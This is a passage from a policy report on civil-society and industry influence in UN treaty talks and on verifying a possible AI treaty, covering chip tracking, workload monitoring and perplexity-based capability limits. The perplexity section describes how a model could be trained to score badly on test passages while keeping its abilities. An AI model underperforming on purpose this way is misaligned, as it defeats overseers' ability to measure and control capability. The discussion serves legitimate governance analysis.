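An NGO could attend the formal meetings on the high seas treaty if it had accreditation from certain earlier UN conferences or consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, a standing accreditation that thousands of groups hold. Between 58 and 67 non-state bodies attended each of the first three sessions, alongside about 130 governments.

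*Pathways of scientific input into intergovernmental negotiations* (Tessnow-von Wysocki and Vadrot, 2024) describes what these observers could do. The UN registered environmental groups, university scientists and businesses all as "NGOs". They could speak only when no more governments wanted to. They also held side events, usually at lunchtime or in the evening, where scientists explained their research to delegates.

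Observers had less access as the bargaining became serious. At the fourth session, in March 2022, pandemic rules restricted their entry to the negotiating rooms, and the UN provided no space for side events. In the last two sessions, observers could not attend the small groups or the president's consultations, where delegates settled the hardest questions. Delegates still wanted scientific advice but had to get it in private conversations, which favoured those who already knew a scientist. According to One Ocean Hub's *Advancing participation in the conservation & sustainable use of marine biodiversity*, civil society had less access than in other environmental negotiations.

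### What campaigners and scientists supplied

The High Seas Alliance did some of its most useful work between formal talks. The pandemic left more than two years between the third and fourth sessions, and in that time the alliance and three governments held online dialogues where delegates could speak without being quoted. One delegate told Tessnow-von Wysocki and Vadrot about plans for monthly meetings to discuss what colleagues had heard in the online dialogues and decide which ideas to refine or abandon.

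Specialists from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments as well as campaign groups, commented on the draft treaty article by article and suggested legal wording (IUCN, 2019; IUCN, 2020). Both documents state that the suggestions are their authors' own and not IUCN policy. In a tribute to the campaigner Kristina Gjerde after her death, OSPAR, the body through which European governments protect the north-east Atlantic, called her "a driving force" behind the vision that became the treaty (OSPAR, 2026). A tribute is weak evidence of influence, but it does show that officials valued her work.

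Campaigners also provided continuity. *The role of NGOs in negotiating the use of biodiversity* (Blasiak, Durussel and colleagues, 2017) examines the UN working group that met nine times between 2006 and 2015. Of the 1,523 people who attended at least one meeting, only 45 attended more than half, and 80% of those 45 represented NGOs or highly industrialised countries. Developing countries often changed their delegates. A newcomer from a small delegation could learn from an NGO why an earlier proposal had failed.

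The delegates' own accounts are the best evidence that this help mattered. Tessnow-von Wysocki and Vadrot's team interviewed 70 people, including 29 state delegates. Some delegates changed their public statements after receiving new scientific information. One described picking up facts at a side event, passing them to colleagues and using them in a speech. But small delegations, which most needed the help, often missed the side events because other meetings took place at the same time.

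Working closely with governments also limited what campaigners could say in public. *To influence those 'out there', change how you work 'in here'* (Datta, 2025) draws on an internal evaluation of an unnamed membership organisation. Some of its members opposed the treaty's more ambitious provisions, so it worked quietly with negotiators. When leaders of a wider coalition wanted to "name and shame" obstructive countries, the organisation objected, and the coalition narrowly avoided a split. Some of the governments negotiating the treaty also funded the organisation's work, which created a possible conflict of interest.

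### How one scientific idea reached the treaty

Scientists' influence on the high seas treaty is easiest to trace in the idea of "ecological connectivity", which holds that currents and migrating animals link distant parts of the ocean. Protecting only the beach where a turtle breeds may not save it if it feeds on the high seas.

*Governing a Divided Ocean* (Tessnow-von Wysocki and Vadrot, 2022) traces how connectivity entered the drafts of the high seas treaty. It draws on 46 statements about connectivity in the researchers' notes from the first three sessions, interviews with seven people, and a comparison of the drafts. The term was missing from the president's guidance document in 2018. Scientists and NGOs published briefings on it and presented their research at side events. A negotiator asked one scientist to convene experts to review whether the high seas were connected to coastal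 waters. The 2019 and 2020 drafts then listed connectivity among the criteria for choosing areas to protect, and it remains in Annex I of the adopted treaty.

Campaigners do not deserve all the credit for the clause. The general idea had already appeared in UN documents in 2010, 2015 and 2017, and governments had their own reasons to use it. Coastal states, for example, could use it to argue that their links to nearby international waters entitled them to more say over those waters. The clause is also modest, because it sets out what parties are to consider when they propose a reserve but does not oblige them to create one.

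Campaigners had less success where they threatened an established industry or a state's control over its own projects. OceanCare's *High Seas Treaty (UNCLOS BBNJ Agreement)* records that the group wanted globally binding standards for assessing and managing harmful activities. The treaty makes assessments compulsory but leaves the final decision to the state in charge of the project. *Prospects of the High Seas Treaty decisively reducing the negative biodiversity impacts* argues that from about midway through the process, the main distant-water fishing states pressed for a text that would have little effect on their fleets. The treaty's deference to fisheries bodies gave those states much of what they wanted.

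### How critics joined the cybercrime talks

The cybercrime committee had unusually open rules on who could take part. NGOs with consultative status could attend, and the chair and UNODC drew up a list of other NGOs, universities and companies for member states to approve, according to Digital Watch. No single government could veto an organisation. In CIVICUS's *The global reach of the UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), Pavlina Pavlova of the Alliance of NGOs on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice calls these rules a "gold standard" and says about 200 organisations joined.

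One beneficiary was the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of more than 155 technology companies, which had no consultative status. In a submission to the committee, it thanked the committee for a "robust and inclusive process" (Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2023). The chair also held five consultations with outside groups between sessions, and people could join some meetings online.

As in the high seas talks, governments moved the most divisive questions into informal meetings that observers could not attend. They also cut observers' speaking time towards the end. The CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss NGO, complained that the consultations in Vienna after the failed February 2024 session were also closed to observers.

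By that session, the critics were working together. More than 100 NGOs set out the minimum changes they wanted, and over 120 security researchers and other experts warned that the treaty could endanger legitimate research. Such researchers break into systems to find flaws before criminals do, and a broad law against unauthorised access could criminalise this work. The day before the last working day, NGOs, companies and technical experts sent the chair a joint letter urging governments to consider withholding their support.

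The committee then suspended its work without agreeing on a treaty. The letter may have encouraged some governments to hold out, but the dispute over crimes and safeguards was enough to prevent agreement without it.

### What the critics gained and lost

Before the February session, *Endgame* (Tennant, 2024) set out the changes sought by one NGO, the Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime. These requests can be compared with the adopted text.

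| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Add Canada's clause stating that nothing in the treaty permits repression | Largely met by Article 6(2), but without Canada's words on discrimination and persecution |
| Require police powers to be necessary and lawful as well as proportionate | The article on safeguards names only proportionality |
| Guarantee judicial review of police powers, without the words "as appropriate" | The treaty mentions review but keeps "as appropriate" |
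| Apply the safeguards to international cooperation too | They cover the police powers a state uses to answer a foreign request, not everything in the chapter on cooperation |
| Stop a four-year maximum sentence from being enough to make a crime "serious" | The four-year test remains |

Global Partners Digital's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* (2024) claims that civil society helped insert the basic human rights protections in Articles 6 and 24. This is plausible, because campaigners had argued for such protections and briefed sympathetic governments. But dozens of governments backed Canada's clause, and the group is judging its own success. The evidence supports the smaller claim that NGOs helped governments that already wanted safeguards to argue for them.

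The same problem arises with the speech offences Russia proposed. Nearly every rights group opposed them, and they are not in the treaty. But the Western states also opposed them, and had enough votes to block a text that included them.

The security researchers got a limited concession. The treaty's article on prevention encourages states to recognise the researchers' legitimate work, as far as national law allows. The treaty still does not exempt them from the crime of illegal access, although it lets states limit that crime to people who had a dishonest purpose.

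Critics judged their influence differently at different times. In January 2024, Cybersecurity Tech Accord complained in *Revisiting the Multistakeholder Manifesto at the 11th Hour* (2024) that drafters had not taken up outsiders' views. Looking back in 2025, Pavlova thought the final text had "greatly benefited" from them. Both may be right, since negotiators made some of the most important changes to the safeguards after January 2024. Pavlova had also expressed disappointment in an earlier interview, CIVICUS's *Whether the Cybercrime Convention will do more good than harm*, saying that the treaty mentions data protection and gender only in weak terms.

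### Influence on ratification

After governments adopted the high seas treaty, the campaigners who had helped with the text worked to bring it into force. At a preparatory meeting in August 2025, the High Seas Alliance (2025) promised to help with ratification "with a renewed sense of urgency". Two states ratified the treaty during the meeting, and it reached its sixtieth ratification three weeks after the meeting ended.

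That timing does not show that the campaign caused the ratifications, because governments were also lobbying one another. France, for example, had used a UN ocean conference in Nice that June to press for more. The academic studies of NGO influence described above cover only the period before adoption. Campaigners probably helped most in countries whose governments already supported the treaty but had not made it a priority, where a reminder and some legal advice could be enough.

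Critics of the cybercrime treaty had a harder task, because they were asking governments to abandon a text those governments had just accepted. Global Partners Digital joined other groups in calling on states not to adopt or ratify it. The General Assembly adopted it anyway. Britain, Australia and many EU countries signed it in Hanoi, although their delegations had been the NGOs' closest allies.

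The critics' own success may be part of the explanation. Pavlova says the treaty contains the bare minimum of human rights standards that members of the Budapest Convention needed to sign and ratify. NGOs helped to secure those standards, which made it easier for Western governments to join a treaty the NGOs still thought dangerous.

Some companies opposed the treaty for different reasons from the rights groups. Most of the large technology firms that had been active in the talks stayed away from Hanoi, although Google attended. Tennant suggests that they may have cared more about avoiding regulation and protecting their profits than about defending human rights. The United States, where many of these firms are based, has not signed, but this may not be because of the companies, since the Trump administration has also withdrawn from much other UN work.

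### The January 2026 deadlock over observers

Governments next had to decide who could observe how the treaty operates. The committee met in Vienna from 26 to 30 January 2026 to write rules for the future conference of the parties. The earlier informal rounds on these rules took place without observers.

Tennant reports that the secretariat's draft offered two models. One would have allowed broad participation in the conference's meetings and automatic entry for groups with consultative status. The European Union, other Western states, Japan and some Latin American countries, including Colombia, supported this model. The other would have required much stricter vetting of outside groups. Its supporters included Russia, Iran, North Korea and the African Group, for which Egypt spoke.

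On the first day, the chair, Saboia, asked for solutions that would let outside groups take part while leaving governments in charge. Most of the compromises proposed afterward would have admitted every group with consultative status and let other groups apply, though states could object. They would also have restricted observers' access to some bodies.

The main obstacle was access to the conference's technical working groups. Supporters of open participation argued that governments could not fight cybercrime without the companies that run the networks and the organisations that help victims. Opponents replied that the process was between governments. They also wanted to limit what observers could discuss, particularly criticism of governments, and to have broad rights to object to any organisation's participation.

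Some compromise texts would have let vetted observers into the working groups by invitation but excluded them from certain meetings and topics. Several states refused even this. On the last day the African Group formally rejected the chair's final compromise, and the session ended without rules. Saboia said cybercriminals were very happy with the result.

The African Group's position may have reflected more than a wish to avoid criticism. Groups that can afford to send people to Vienna often come from rich countries, so open admission does not give every region an equal voice. Travel grants and online access would address this better than strict vetting, which could also exclude African NGOs that their own governments dislike.

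Talks will resume in January 2027 from a text that Mexico proposed. That text would admit observers to the working groups for only one session at a time and forbid them to discuss the situation in particular countries (Pielemeier, Hickok and Anjum, *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention*, 2026). Under these rules, a group with evidence that police had used the treaty to track down an exiled journalist would be unable to name the country responsible.

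Tennant thinks closed working groups are one of the main reasons the review system of the UN treaty on organised crime is failing, though he works for an NGO that wants access to them. His point matters for AI because observers who are useful while governments write a treaty may have no right to check later whether governments obey it, unless the treaty gives them one.

### Who would advise AI negotiators

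The scientists in the high seas talks usually had no products that the treaty would restrict. In AI, the companies that a treaty would regulate hold much of the relevant knowledge. They know how they trained their models, what their unreleased systems can do and which safeguards have failed. Diplomats might have to rely on a company to tell them whether a proposed test is practical, even though that company would later have to pass it.

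The alliance between companies and campaigners in the cybercrime talks would also be hard to repeat in AI talks. Both wanted to limit governments' power to demand people's data. On AI, many campaigners would want governments to have more power over the companies.

Negotiators could get some of their advice from an independent panel of scientists that attends the whole negotiation and answers questions from every delegation, as Tessnow-von Wysocki and Vadrot recommend. The UN's scientific panel on AI could do this if governments widened its role, and the national institutes that test models could lend staff. These experts would still need access to unreleased models, which companies will not always grant unless a law requires it.

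Secrecy would also be a larger problem. AI negotiators might have to discuss where chips are located, how to protect model weights and what inspectors may see in a data centre. Direct talks between the United States and China would not have to admit observers. Even in the high seas talks, which dealt with few military secrets, the final bargaining took place in private.

Outsiders could still influence closed talks. Interviewees told Tessnow-von Wysocki and Vadrot that governments form their positions before a session and seldom change them during it, so excluded campaigners could brief ministries and parliaments beforehand. But wealthy companies can do that more easily than small NGOs, so closing the talks would probably weaken campaigners more than industry.

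### What campaigners and companies ask for on AI

The high seas campaigners disagreed about tactics but broadly wanted the same thing, a strong treaty. AI campaigners disagree about the goal itself.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines tried to unite people around a general demand that governments agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that should never be allowed, and back them with strong enforcement. CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley launched the call in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 prominent people signed at first, including Nobel laureates and some senior staff of AI companies.

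The organisers gave examples, such as letting AI control the launch of nuclear weapons or building systems that copy themselves without human permission. But the call left governments to decide what to ban. This helped people with different priorities to sign, so their signatures do not show agreement on any particular ban. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not begun to negotiate the agreement the call sought.

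Other campaigners want something more specific. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Some groups want to start with mandatory testing. Others prioritise harms such as surveillance and discrimination, and worry that talk of extinction distracts governments from them. A negotiator who heard all these requests could reasonably conclude that civil society had no common position, and choose whichever request best suited their government.

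Companies have also asked for limits, as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did at the Security Council. These requests make it harder for a government to argue that its own industry would not accept safety rules. They may be sincere, since a company can want a rule that binds both itself and its rivals.

A company's general support for regulation does not show which specific rules it will accept. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems. A month later *Time* magazine reported that the company had lobbied the European Union to soften parts of its AI Act. The two positions can be consistent, because a company may want strict rules for future systems and lighter ones for its current products. Negotiators would learn more by asking each company to comment publicly on a draft limit, including the number in it.

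### Whether industry would capture the talks

The objection to giving companies a role is that they would use it to weaken the rules or burden smaller competitors. *Negotiating Plastics Futures* (Stöfen-O'Brien, 2025) describes complaints about conflicts of interest and undue influence in the UN talks on plastic pollution. It cites a report in *The Guardian* that plastics lobbyists were the largest group at the late 2024 session in South Korea.

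Fishing is a closer comparison, because fishing companies sit on government delegations. Greenpeace's *Corporate influence on high seas fisheries management* (2026) found many industry representatives on the delegations that major fishing powers send to regional fisheries bodies. It found no comparable presence on delegations to the high seas treaty's preparatory sessions, but the industry seemed to influence those sessions indirectly, through national governments and the fisheries bodies.

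At the last preparatory session, in spring 2026, Greenpeace accused the fisheries bodies of a "power-grab" over draft rules on their role in conservation decisions. The bodies' leaders told Mongabay that they wanted only efficient cooperation (*At high seas treaty summit, a dispute over fisheries managers' role*, 2026). Whoever is right, the fishing industry had little direct presence at these sessions but could still affect them through the fisheries bodies.

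The best argument against excluding AI companies altogether is that they would still lobby their own governments and could place advisers on national delegations, where other countries might not notice them. If companies attended openly as observers, campaigners and rival firms could at least hear and challenge what they said.

If AI negotiations are open to outside groups, they would need rules on how those groups take part. Greenpeace wants delegates to the high seas conference to disclose all their affiliations, according to Oceanographic's *High seas treaty must stop the lobbyists and bring the science*. AI negotiators could require the same disclosure and keep company staff out of the meetings that decide on limits. Stöfen-O'Brien suggests the World Health Organization's rules for dealing with outside groups as a possible guide. Those rules distinguish between supplying evidence, giving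 money and campaigning for a policy. With similar rules, a treaty body could accept a company's test data but refuse its funding.

WHO goes further with tobacco companies and does not engage with them at all. Governments don't need the companies' help, because independent doctors can measure what smoking does to people. Independent experts could do the same for AI only if they could test the companies' most capable models themselves. Until then, negotiators could learn from disclosure who employs an adviser, but not whether the adviser's account of an unreleased model is true.

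## What was left out, and whether rivals would bind themselves on AI

Neither UN treaty required a major power to give up any military strength. The high seas treaty does not apply to warships, and the cybercrime treaty lets a state withhold evidence if sharing it might harm its security. An AI treaty could not avoid the question of military strength so easily, because the United States and China are competing over frontier AI itself.

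### Warships and fishing

Article 4 of the high seas treaty excludes every warship, military aircraft and naval support vessel. Other government ships on non-commercial service, such as coastguard patrol boats, must follow only the part on marine genetic resources. A navy can therefore hold a sonar exercise that may disturb whales without first publishing an environmental assessment. Its government need only ensure its ships act consistently with the treaty "so far as is reasonable and practicable", using measures that do not impair the ships' operations.

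The treaty also covers fishing only in part. A company can catch tuna on the high seas and sell it as food without following the rules on genetic resources, though they apply if someone studies the tuna's genes to develop a medicine. Deferring to fisheries bodies in protected areas weakens the treaty more than excluding warships does, because fishing harms far more marine life than navies do.

It is hard to know whether the major powers would have rejected a treaty that covered their navies, because negotiators did not test this. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea already exempted warships from its environmental rules, and the high seas treaty repeated the exemption.

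### Grounds for withholding evidence

Article 40 of the cybercrime treaty tells parties to give each other the "widest measure" of legal help, and then lists reasons for refusing it. The text published by the Council of the European Union, where EU governments meet, includes these:

| Ground for refusal | Example |
|---|---|
| The act is not a crime in the state that receives the request | Police ask for the records of someone who insulted a president online |
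| The matter is trivial | The fraud involved a few dollars |
| Helping would probably harm the state's sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests | The suspect also works for the state's intelligence service |
| The state's own law would forbid the same step in a similar case at home | Police want messages that a local court could not order a company to hand over |
| The request appears intended to punish someone for their politics, religion, race or similar | The suspect is an exiled opposition leader |

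A state must give reasons for refusing to help, and it cannot refuse merely to protect bank secrecy. Before refusing on security grounds, it must discuss whether it could help under certain conditions. But it decides for itself whether its security is at risk, so a government that tolerates hackers because they also spy for it could refuse to give their victims any help.

The cybercrime treaty does not restrict what intelligence agencies do to other countries' networks. Governments discuss that in the separate UN talks on information security.

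Most of these grounds were familiar too, since the UN's 2000 convention against organised crime has nearly the same list. In both the cybercrime and high seas treaties, governments protected their security with wording they had accepted before, which left them free to argue about payments, marine reserves and speech crimes. The treaties succeeded even though they addressed these real conflicts of interest between rivals, but they avoided the rivals' armed forces and spies.

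### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention shows what governments protected when they negotiated binding rules on AI itself. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations partly from seven interviews, including some with officials who took part. The Council's 46 member states had votes. The United States was a non-voting observer, but it and the European Commission dominated the talks.

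Article 3 of the text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), sets different rules for different activities:

| Activity | What the convention requires |
|---|---|
| AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | Parties must apply the convention |
| AI used by other companies | Parties must address the risks but can choose how |
| AI used to protect national security | Parties need not apply the convention, though other international law still applies |
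| Research on systems not yet available for use | Excluded, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence | Excluded |

The United States was mainly responsible for the flexible rule on companies. It said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for government uses of AI. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, and the Biden administration had little power to do so without new legislation. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. The EU wanted the convention to cover companies by default and let states exempt them, but it gave way to keep the United States involved. In return, each state must declare how it will deal with companies.

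Every party must do something about the risks from companies, but it can decide that something short of the convention's own rules is enough. Neither Hoxtell's term for this, "opt-in", nor the one Javadi uses in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, "opt-out", fits well. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's rules to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

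The two sides reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, because governments that abused human rights, such as China's, could then join only by accepting limits on their security services. EU member states regarded security as a national matter and had just secured an exemption for it in the AI Act. They gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on security, and the United States eventually accepted a similar exemption in the convention. As Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) points out, this exemption applies whatever type of organisation does the work, so it can cover a private company that builds AI for an intelligence agency.

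China and Russia did not take part in these talks, so the governments that insisted on the exemption were protecting their security work from rules written with their own allies. They would probably be at least as protective in a treaty with their rivals.

For extreme AI risk, the exclusion of research may matter even more. A company could train a model that could help someone design a pathogen, keep it in the laboratory, and remain outside the convention. A human rights treaty can reasonably exclude research, but a treaty that limited training would have to cover it, because training is part of research and development. Hoxtell reports that officials broadly resisted detailed rules on research because they feared stifling innovation.

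The companies do not seem to have found the convention threatening. Hoxtell notes that far fewer of their representatives came to the main meetings after July 2023, when a draft showed that the convention would probably not impose new duties on them directly.

The United States signed the convention when it opened for signature in September 2024, but Hoxtell thinks the country is highly unlikely to ratify it under President Trump. By late October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed, but only the EU had ratified, in May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. As with the high seas treaty, negotiators made concessions to the United States that may remain after it has lost interest in joining, although Canada, Japan and Britain wanted the same flexibility and have also signed.

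Javadi thinks a UN treaty on AI could go the opposite way: governments might adopt a strict treaty covering both companies and national security, which the AI powers would then refuse to join, just as nuclear-armed states have stayed out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. He would still prefer a strong treaty with fewer members, because its members could persuade others to join later. That could work for rules on how governments use AI, but it would hardly work for a limit on training if the United States and China refused to join.

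### Why one outsider matters more with AI

A cybercrime treaty becomes more useful with each new party, because any two parties can exchange evidence. Forty parties make 780 possible pairs, and a forty-first adds 40 more. If a country stays out, the others go without its help but can still help one another.

A limit on frontier AI is different because a single violation may cause the harm the limit is meant to prevent. Suppose each state capable of breaking the limit has a 95% chance of complying, whatever the others do. With two such states, the chance that both comply is about 90%. With ten, the chance that all comply is about 60%. If cheaper training made more states capable of breaking the limit, the agreement would become less reliable even if no government became less trustworthy.

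Real governments also react to one another. A government may be more willing to comply if it sees its rivals complying, and it may start its own project if it suspects a violation.

An AI treaty differs less from a cybercrime treaty if few outsiders are capable of doing harm. A country without advanced chips or experienced researchers cannot undo a training limit just by refusing to sign, and parties could also keep chips from outsiders. If a secret project produced a model weaker than those already in use, the violation might do little damage.

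### When it pays to comply

A government has reason to keep a promise it could gain from breaking only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a government would gain 10 units of benefit by secretly breaking a limit on AI, and would lose 40 through sanctions and lost trust if caught. The expected result of cheating is then 10 − 40*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection. Cheating leaves the government worse off on average only when *p* exceeds 25%.

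This calculation assumes that the government keeps the benefit after other states catch it. If they catch it early enough to stop the project, it gets the 40-point penalty and no benefit. The chance of detection then has to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty:

| Gain from cheating | Detection needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Detection needed if others stop the project in time |
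|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25% | 20% |
| 30 | 75% | 43% |
| 100 | Even certain detection is not enough | 71% |
| 400 | Even certain detection is not enough | 91% |

In the last two rows, a secret project could give a country a decisive lead in AI, and with it a lasting military or economic advantage worth 100 points. A 40-point penalty would not deter the country, even if detection were certain. Other states could threaten a larger penalty, but a country with such an advantage might be able to ignore their sanctions, so they would have to discover the project before it succeeded.

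It is uncertain whether AI can give anyone a lead this large. If a rival could catch up in six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated for the nearest Chinese company, the gain might be closer to 10 than to 100, and imperfect inspections could be enough. But a government that believes a decisive lead is possible could break an agreement even if it is wrong.

### Finding the chips

To detect violations of a limit on training, inspectors would have to locate the world's existing AI chips, keep track of new ones, and verify what all of them were doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for doing this and finds that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

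They consider new chips the easier problem today because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. If this worked, the only hidden chips would be those sold before the agreement began.

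Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey in which Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the world already had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them but identified the buildings housing only 15%. It searched public sources for large sites, so governments with intelligence agencies could probably find many more. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

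Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues want to monitor anyone with more than 16 H100s. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would need little more than a day to perform 10²⁴ operations, their draft's upper limit. Even 1,000, which satellites may miss, would take less than two weeks. To enforce a limit that low, inspectors would also need sales records, electricity data and informers.

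Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training comes to require fewer chips, searching for hidden chips will become unworkable before the other two tasks do. A small facility looks like an ordinary building, employs few people and leaves fewer records. They looked only at technical feasibility, so political resistance to inspections could cause problems sooner.

### Checking what known chips are doing

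Inspectors can visit a data centre once they know where it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible with current methods, but too labour-intensive for constant monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would look for active deception and destroy some hardware to test it, are not yet feasible.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the parties jointly monitor the gates and fences of data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at missile factories. It estimates that governments could have this working in under two years, since data centres already have fences and cameras. Such monitoring could show that nobody had added or removed chips, but not whether the chips were training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions.

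Researchers have begun to test ways of telling these apart. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip running a small model. The method learns the pattern of electric current during the operator's declared work and raises an alarm if the pattern changes, so it does not need examples of cheating.

The sensor recorded about 23 hours of current. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

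That rate may be too high for a large data centre. With 10,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Training a frontier model uses thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raised them together. Kimpson's experiment used a single chip, so it could not show how well this would work.

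The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the system could later miss hidden training and give inspectors no sign of the failure. Inspectors would have to control what ran on the chips while they made the recording. Kimpson also did not test the method against an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to defeat the detector.

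Kimpson summarises two other experiments from 2026, which used software that had learned from examples of both training and permitted work. The software identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy under ordinary conditions. But in one experiment, it detected only 43% of training that was disguised in a way it had not encountered before.

Inspectors would sometimes need to examine the AI work itself, which companies want to keep secret. "Confidential computing" lets a chip process data without revealing it to the chip's owner, and recent Nvidia chips support it. Lawfare describes an experiment in which organisations ran a computation together while keeping their own data private, and argues that this technology is probably good enough to begin verification. But governments would have to trust the chip, and China may not trust one designed in the United States.

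Some proposals try to avoid that problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The devices would record a digital fingerprint of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the original data for any period, confirm that it matched the fingerprint, and check it in a secure facility. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another design that could use off-the-shelf parts and existing AI chips. That design would still need guards and inspectors to make sure the equipment was wired correctly.

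*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. According to the study, the prospects are much worse for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where governments would have strong political reasons to resist detailed inspection.

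People can also reveal what sensors miss, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines technical checks with checks on personnel, including whistleblower programmes. A government hiding a large project would have to keep many engineers quiet. But whistleblowers in authoritarian countries might risk prison, so these programmes would work less well there.

If no method provided enough assurance, inspectors could have the chips switched off, as the draft by Scher and colleagues requires. It is much easier to confirm that a chip is off than to find out what it is computing. But companies would lose the use of chips that might be doing harmless work. Better sensors could reduce that loss and also make an agreement safer.

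### Why capability is hard to measure

Inspectors also need a clear definition of what the treaty prohibits. A limit on what models can do would last longer than one on computing operations, if governments could agree on how to measure it.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman similarly proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

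Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Models actually use pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) If it gave the *N* words that really came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

For example, if a model gave two correct words probabilities of 50% and 12.5%, their product is 0.0625 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model would have a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

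A treaty could bar developers from training a model below a certain perplexity until they met safety conditions. Unlike a limit on the number of computing operations used in training, this rule would still apply if someone found a way to train the same model with fewer operations.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He warned that companies could easily game the measure, and that it would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

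A perplexity limit would restrict how well a model can predict ordinary text. But a model that spends months practising how to break into computer networks may become far more dangerous without getting better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model through practice.

The rule would also give companies a new reason to cheat. They normally want their models to predict text well, but here a poor score would let them continue. A developer could train a model to do badly on the test passages while keeping its other abilities. Inspectors could keep the passages secret, but governments would still have to choose them. A Chinese model might do better on Chinese text and an American model on English, and a model's score on computer code is a poor guide to its score on novels.

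A treaty could set thresholds on several measures and require closer examination of any model that crossed one of them. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose works this way. The thresholds would not have to be perfect, but governments would need to trust the testers.

### What nuclear and chemical inspections suggest

When the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their arms race, they chose limits they could check from a distance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how Soviet objections to on-site inspections had obstructed earlier agreements. The agreements of the early 1970s therefore relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence. The 1972 agreement on strategic weapons, for instance, limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads.

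Inspectors later gained more access under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Soviet inspectors worked at a missile plant in Utah while Americans did the same in the Soviet Union, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. AI negotiators could also widen access in stages, starting with very large data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes trial inspections that would check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, so that inspectors learn little about a company's secrets.

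Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 arrangements for checking compliance in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases (95%), compared with 53% in larger agreements, which made more use of international bodies. The researchers recommend that governments begin with direct oversight of AI laboratories while preparing for an international inspectorate. Beginning with direct oversight would suit an agreement between the United States and China better than a universal treaty, because most governments have few people who could inspect a frontier developer.

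An international inspectorate would also need many staff or extensive automation. The Alva Myrdal Centre reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, or a little over two per facility. A data centre can switch from permitted to prohibited work in seconds, so two visits a year would be of little use without continuously running sensors.

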